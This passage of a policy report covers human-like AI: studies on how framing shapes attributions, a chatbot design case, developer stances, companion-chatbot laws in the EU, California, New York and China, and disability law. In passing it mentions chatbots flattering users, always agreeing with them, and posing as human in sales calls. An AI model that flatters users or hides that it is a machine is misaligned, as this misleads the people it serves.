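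The wording made little or no difference. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favored no effect, and on the last, about how AI will compare with teachers, it was inconclusive. People's opinions can change in one sitting, though. Another 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI and came away with a worse opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues note that small effects of wording could still build up over years of reading.

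Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 people either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models could do things like remember or have intentions. A second study with 604 people had the same result.

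The two findings are compatible. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the content the same, while Chen and colleagues changed the message itself. They also asked about different things, and someone could come to believe that a chatbot has intentions but still blame the restaurant when the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. If both results hold up, a company that advertises its product as a companion has more influence on what people believe than a journalist who writes that a model "thinks."

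Neither study asked what participants thought of other people, so they don't show whether the vocabulary helps or hurts people who are called robotic. The reasons given for using it could do harm. Bender and Inie object to saying that a chatbot "told" someone something, because telling involves understanding and a desire to communicate. But some autism researchers have claimed that autistic people are less motivated to share things psychologically with others. A reader who took the desire to communicate as the test of a real speaker might apply that test to a child who rarely speaks. It would be safer to explain why a chatbot isn't a person by describing what it is and how it works, without listing social skills it lacks.

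### A customer-service chatbot

The proposals conflict most clearly when a company has to choose between them. For example, when a phone company has charged a customer twice, its chatbot might reply, "Oh no, I totally get how frustrating that is!" and go on for a while before mentioning the refund.

The company could remove the warmth from the chatbot's replies, so that it would write, "We charged you twice for May. You'll get the refund within five days." This is better for customers who prefer literal language or are still learning English. It could be worse for a widow who writes to close her husband's account and gets a reply in the same tone. The chatbot's tone may also affect the company's human agents, because customers learn from it what a machine sounds like. They may then mistake an agent who sounds similar for a machine, whether the agent is plain-spoken or has to read out a gushing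 script.

Alternatively, the company could vary the style, giving some customers chatty replies and others curt ones. Customers might gradually learn that a curt reply is neither hostile nor mechanical. But people who want a refund haven't agreed to be taught tolerance. If they rate the curt replies poorly, the company will probably drop them, and may conclude from the ratings that the chatty style is better.

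The chatbot could instead ask whether the customer wants short answers or a more conversational style. That would serve both the customer who wants the facts and the widow, as long as they notice the question. The company should avoid calling the options "robotic" and "human," because those labels would imply a ranking of people. Asking wouldn't help the agents, though, because most customers would still associate the style they picked with machines.

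A combination would work better than any of these alone. The chatbot should stop saying that it understands the customer's frustration, because there is little reason to believe it does. It can still say that the company is sorry, which is polite and can be true, since the company made the mistake. It can ask customers once which style they prefer and remember the answer. To protect its human agents, the company would have to tell customers when they have reached a person and let the agents depart from the script.

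### What the developers want

Leading developers have not rejected human-like traits. Guillaud recounts a disagreement between the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and Amanda Askell, who is responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude. Shneiderman wants chatbots to stop saying "I." He thinks of a chatbot as a tool, like a map application, which gives directions without chatting about the trip. Askell replies that tools have no judgment, and that a wrench never tells anyone not to build something. She wants Claude to be human-like enough to explain its limits and its refusals.

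This is a good argument for software that can refuse, but a weaker one for giving it a personality. A bank's website can decline a payment and explain why without having a personality. According to Guillaud, the document that sets out Claude's values goes well beyond refusals and describes Claude as having a playful wit, intellectual curiosity and "functional emotions" that Claude should not suppress. If Claude expressed such emotions to a user without qualification, Babel and colleagues would presumably put it at Level 3, which they reserve for rare cases. Their disagreement with Anthropic is about more than style, because their framework rests on the assumption that a machine's claims to feel anything are false.

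OpenAI also works on human-like qualities. Guillaud reports that Laurentia Romaniuk, who is responsible for model behavior there, has written about the many hours her team spent on ChatGPT's "EQ," or emotional intelligence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In presenting the Spec, OpenAI compares the model to "a high-integrity human assistant" but says users and developers can override most of the guidelines.

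That is closer to user choice than to any of the other proposals. However, the Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. If the phone company built its chatbot this way and told it always to be cheerful, that instruction could override a customer's request for plain answers.

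## Laws on human-like AI and whom they protect

OpenAI can change its Model Spec at any time, but companies can't override the rules for human-like AI that California, New York, the European Union and China have introduced since 2025. Most of these rules protect people who might become too attached to a machine or mistake it for a human. They offer much less protection to people whom others mistake for machines, who have to rely mainly on older laws against discrimination.

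### Four laws and the systems they cover

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, covers the most products. Article 50 requires companies to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know from the start that they are dealing with AI. This applies whether or not the system seems human. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list chatbots, humanoid robots, avatars and robotic pets as examples of such systems. A company can skip the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that the system is AI, but the Commission wants this exception to apply only where almost no doubt remains.

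Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on July 27, provided the extra time, as the law firm Cooley notes.

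California's SB 243 is narrower. The California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots* defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, but it doesn't define "human-like." Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, according to the Legislature's bill analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025). They must always tell users they know to be minors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law on children's safety. That law requires developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

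New York's S9051B goes beyond disclosure by restricting how chatbots may behave with minors. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," so it can apply to general-purpose assistants as well as companions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve features that operators may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has emotions, or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user. It also may not flatter the user, offer personal opinions or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The list also covers sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Customer service bots are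 exempt if they can't discuss anything else.

Five Chinese government agencies issued rules for "anthropomorphic" AI services in April 2026. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, the rules apply to services that imitate a human's personality, thinking and communication style and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover ordinary customer service or work assistants. Providers must tell users they are dealing with AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

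| Law | Who can act | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | National authorities, the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Injured users, by suing | Damages | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York S9051B | The state attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and deletion of data | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
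| China's interim measures | The internet regulator and other agencies | Up to 200,000 yuan, or an order to stop the service | In force since July 15, 2026 |

SB 243 is distinctive because it lets injured users sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because the damages could be large. Under S9051B, a New Yorker can only file a complaint, which the attorney general may or may not take up.

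### Whether the rules help people who seem robotic

Requiring AI to be identified could help people who sound like machines. If every AI agent announced itself at the start of a call, customers who heard no announcement could assume a person had answered, and call center workers would have less need to prove they are human. But Article 50 requires no notice when a person reviews an AI-written message and sends it as their own. An email without a notice could therefore still contain a chatbot's words, so the correspondent who doubted Rua Williams could not have used the lack of a notice to tell whether a chatbot wrote the email.

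The Commission's advice on when it is obvious that a system is a machine could work against people with flat or unusual voices. It tells companies to consider speech patterns and whether a system has a "robot voice" or a "genuine human-sounding voice." This is reasonable advice about machines, but these people's voices are genuine too. The harm is probably slight, because companies can rarely use the exception for obvious cases and few customers will read the guidelines.

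Disabled people appear in the guidelines mainly as an audience that is easy to mislead. The Commission expects less awareness from the average member of an audience that includes disabled people, older people or minors. It includes people with "cognitive, physical or mental disabilities," although using a wheelchair doesn't affect whether someone can recognize a chatbot. The result is still good for users, because almost any chatbot open to the public needs a notice, and companies must make that notice understandable to disabled people. The Commission could have reached the same result by pointing out that many people of all kinds fail to recognize chatbots.

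China's rules come closest to addressing the exclusion of groups. They prohibit services from generating content that spreads ethnic hatred or discrimination or insults people. That could cover a chatbot that mocks a minority's speech, but not one that simply always talks like the majority. The same article prohibits content that departs from "core socialist values," so the agencies can also use the article against political speech. The rules also call for more diverse training data, but to make the output safer rather than to represent more kinds of people.

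SB 243 and S9051B don't address exclusion. The New York State Senate's announcement of S9051B describes its purpose as protecting children from companion chatbots. A law with that purpose can be worthwhile without dealing with prejudice. It can also affect disabled people in ways its supporters may not have considered.

### What limits on simulated relationships take away

One of the twelve features New York bans is using a minor's health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the information about the allergy.

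The same rule could take away help that disabled children have arranged for themselves. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she is dyslexic and asks for short sentences. She may have to explain this again the next day. An operator could try saving "short sentences" as a setting without the reason, but the law also covers "matters personal to the user," and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will interpret that phrase.

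Role-play is another problem. Autistic people use SocialWise to rehearse everyday encounters, with a chatbot playing the other person. S9051B prohibits output suggesting that a chatbot is a "real or fictional" human character, so a 17-year-old may be unable to practice for a job interview with a chatbot as the interviewer. Some of the other limits, such as a ban on flattery, would make chatbots more useful for practice for users like the autistic men in Israel, who complained that AI always agrees with them.

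The limits also apply to adults, because an operator has to treat every user as a minor until it has checked their age. Claiming to be an adult isn't enough. Operators have to offer more than one way of checking, including at least one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous. But S9051B doesn't require any of them to be accessible. A blind adult who can't line up a camera, or someone whose face makes age-estimation software inaccurate, could be limited to the children's version.

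Technology companies object for other reasons. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, thinks the law could restrict tutoring and homework tools and may violate the First Amendment. The group has an interest in fewer rules, but its point about tutoring is fair, because it is odd to bar a tutor from implying a "professional relationship" with a pupil.

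These limits would be much harder to justify for adults. An isolated woman who knows her companion is software and wants it to act fond of her is no more deceived than someone who cries at a film. Taking her companion away wouldn't necessarily bring her human company. A better law for adults would prohibit a machine from claiming feelings when the user hasn't asked for a character, and require it to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks what it is. Article 50 already requires the truthful answer, since the Commission wants disclosure whenever a user asks.

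China's draft rules on human-like AI would have banned services from imitating an older user's relatives, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. The final rules drop that ban and instead require providers to warn older users of the risks and respond to their requests for help. They also encourage companionship services for older people and support for "people with special needs," according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

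The final rules also require a provider to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user seems about to attempt suicide. This could save lives, but it could also expose a disabled adult's private conversations to a relative who controls or mistreats them. Providers that rely on software to detect distress may also misjudge it in people who express it in unusual ways. In a Chinese journal article on the rules, Dong and Wang (2026) criticize the regulators for identifying vulnerable users by a single criterion and propose considering mental condition as well. That might protect more people, but providers would first have to find out, or guess, which users have a mental illness.

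### Denying personhood to AI, and banning lifelike AI

Some American states have legislated on the legal status of machines rather than their behavior. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law stops government bodies from recognizing AI, plants, bodies of water or weather as legal persons. Both laws are evidently aimed as much at rights for nature as at rights for robots. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, focuses on AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company.

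These measures respond to the worry that Birhane and colleagues raised about companies using their machines' rights to escape regulation. They don't take anything away from humans or require anyone to pass a test of reason or warmth. They also don't help people whom others call robotic, who already have legal personhood but need better treatment. A legislature can decide who may own property, but declaring that machines can't feel doesn't make it true. If a future machine could suffer, Ohio's declaration would be an obstacle to protecting it, even from torture.

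Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately*, published in October 2026, proposes that robots should "look and sound like robots." It argues that letting AI appear human has no benefit, and predicts that companies will exploit the confusion by demanding rights for their products. A ban would prevent some deception, such as the sales call from "Daniel" in Brisbane, but its drafters would need to define what a robot sounds like. If the law defined it as a flat voice, literal wording and no small talk, it would require machines to talk the way many people think autistic people talk.

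A ban on synthetic voices that sound human could hurt people who speak through machines. Someone who has lost their voice to a disease may type what they want to say and have a device read it aloud. Under the ban, that person would have to sound like a robot. An exception for assistive devices could solve this, as long as companies still found it worthwhile to develop the voices for a much smaller market.

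Requiring machines to identify themselves with a signal would be safer than requiring them to speak in a certain style. A robot could have a visible mark on its chest, and a voice assistant could say that it is a machine. The Commission suggests such labels and spoken notices, and does not consider a tone sufficient by itself. Regulators could enforce this rule without deciding how humans talk, and machines could be blunt or chatty without people learning to think of either style as inhuman.

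### What discrimination and accessibility laws already cover

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 prohibits disability discrimination by employers with at least 15 workers, by state and local governments, and by businesses open to the public. An employer may not use a test that tends to screen out disabled applicants unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. If software interviewed a man with Parkinson's disease for a bookkeeping job and gave him a low score for warmth because his face hardly moves, he could challenge the test. The employer would have trouble explaining why bookkeeping requires an expressive face, but would have a better argument if the job were greeting hotel guests.

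The ADA also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to be disabled. An applicant rejected because an interviewer took her flat voice for a sign of autism may have a claim even if she isn't autistic. But that part of the law doesn't entitle her to an accommodation, such as a written interview. A call center agent whose customers mistake her for a machine probably has no claim, since nobody has treated her as disabled.

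Speakers of African American English have to rely on other laws. American employment law prohibits discrimination by race, sex and national origin but doesn't mention dialect, so if software gave an applicant a low score because of her speech, she would need to connect the score to her race. She would also have to know about the score, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. This may limit the protection these laws offer more than any gap in their wording.

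It is unclear how far the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers chatbots, because American courts disagree about whether a business that exists only online is a "public accommodation," the legal term for places such as shops and restaurants. A physical store with an inaccessible chatbot is therefore easier to sue than an online-only business that offers a companion app.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 28, 2025, avoids this problem by listing the products and services it covers, including online shops, ticket machines and consumer banking. Banks must make their customer identification methods accessible, so a bank that requires customers to smile for the camera would need to offer an alternative to someone with facial paralysis. Companion chatbots and home robots are not listed as products in their own right, and the Commission states that Article 50 adds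 no accessibility requirements to those in other laws.

The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and this may be its most useful rule for people with unexpressive faces. An employer in the EU cannot legally use software to infer from a worker's face or voice whether she is enthusiastic. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about the body, so it does not apply to software that rates the warmth of her emails. It also does not apply to software that detects a smile or a glance without inferring a feeling, so a robot could still count each time an autistic child looks at its face and reward the child for it.

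### Proposals to close the gap

In 2021 the European Disability Forum, an umbrella group of disability organizations, helped draft a joint statement with digital rights groups on the proposed AI Act. The statement called for risky systems to be assessed for their effects on people's rights before they were used, and for accessibility requirements covering AI in general. The final Act partly met both demands. It requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems on the groups likely to be affected, and it requires high-risk systems to be accessible. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot generally doesn't.

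The duty to assess effects on rights also takes effect late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Before the Omnibus was adopted, Agent Liability EU expected the deadline for impact assessments to move to December 2, 2027. Orrick also reports that the Omnibus gives companies more legal room to process personal data to detect bias. This may help disabled people, because a company can't check whether its product works worse for them without data on disability.

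An impact assessment can easily miss a small group. Suppose a company tests a voice assistant on 1,000 people and it understands 970 of them, a success rate of 97 percent. If 40 of the testers have a speech disability and all 30 failures are among them, the assistant understands only 25 percent of that group. To notice this, the company would have to recruit enough people with speech disabilities and report their results separately. It should also ask them what to test, because engineers may not think to check whether the assistant interrupts someone who pauses for a long time.

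Legislators could build on assessments that companies already have to do. California's audits are about children. In China, providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins. That assessment must cover the protection of minors and older people, and legislators could add disabled people in one line. But a company can't easily assess whether its chatbot makes users think less of people who talk differently. That would take a long experiment of a kind researchers haven't yet run. It would make more sense for governments to pay for a few good experiments than to require every company to estimate the effect without them.

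Accessibility standards are the most practical of the proposals, because an inspector can check compliance. A standard for chatbots could require a text option wherever there is a voice option, a setting for short and literal replies, and no time limit on answering. A standard for robots could require that every function work without speech or eye contact. These rules would help disabled users a lot, but they would do little for a disabled employee whose colleagues use chatbots and think she sounds like one.

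Funders can influence research before it leads to a product. In the United States, federal law already prohibits disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money. A funder could go further and pay for a robot for autistic children only if autistic people had helped choose its purpose. Few of the robot projects that Rizvi and co-authors reviewed would have met that condition. Researchers might satisfy it by adding one friendly adviser to an application. To make that harder, the funder could set aside money for autistic partners and require their agreement before releasing the second year's budget. These rules would not affect companies that pay for their own research.

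Professional codes apply to some of the people who work at those companies. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, tells its members in its code of ethics to make technology as inclusive and accessible as possible. It can expel a member who breaks the code, but an engineer doesn't need to be a member to get a job. Conferences and journals have more influence over researchers, who need to publish. They could ask everyone who submits a paper on human-like AI which people the AI's "human" behavior was modeled on, and reject the paper if they can't answer.
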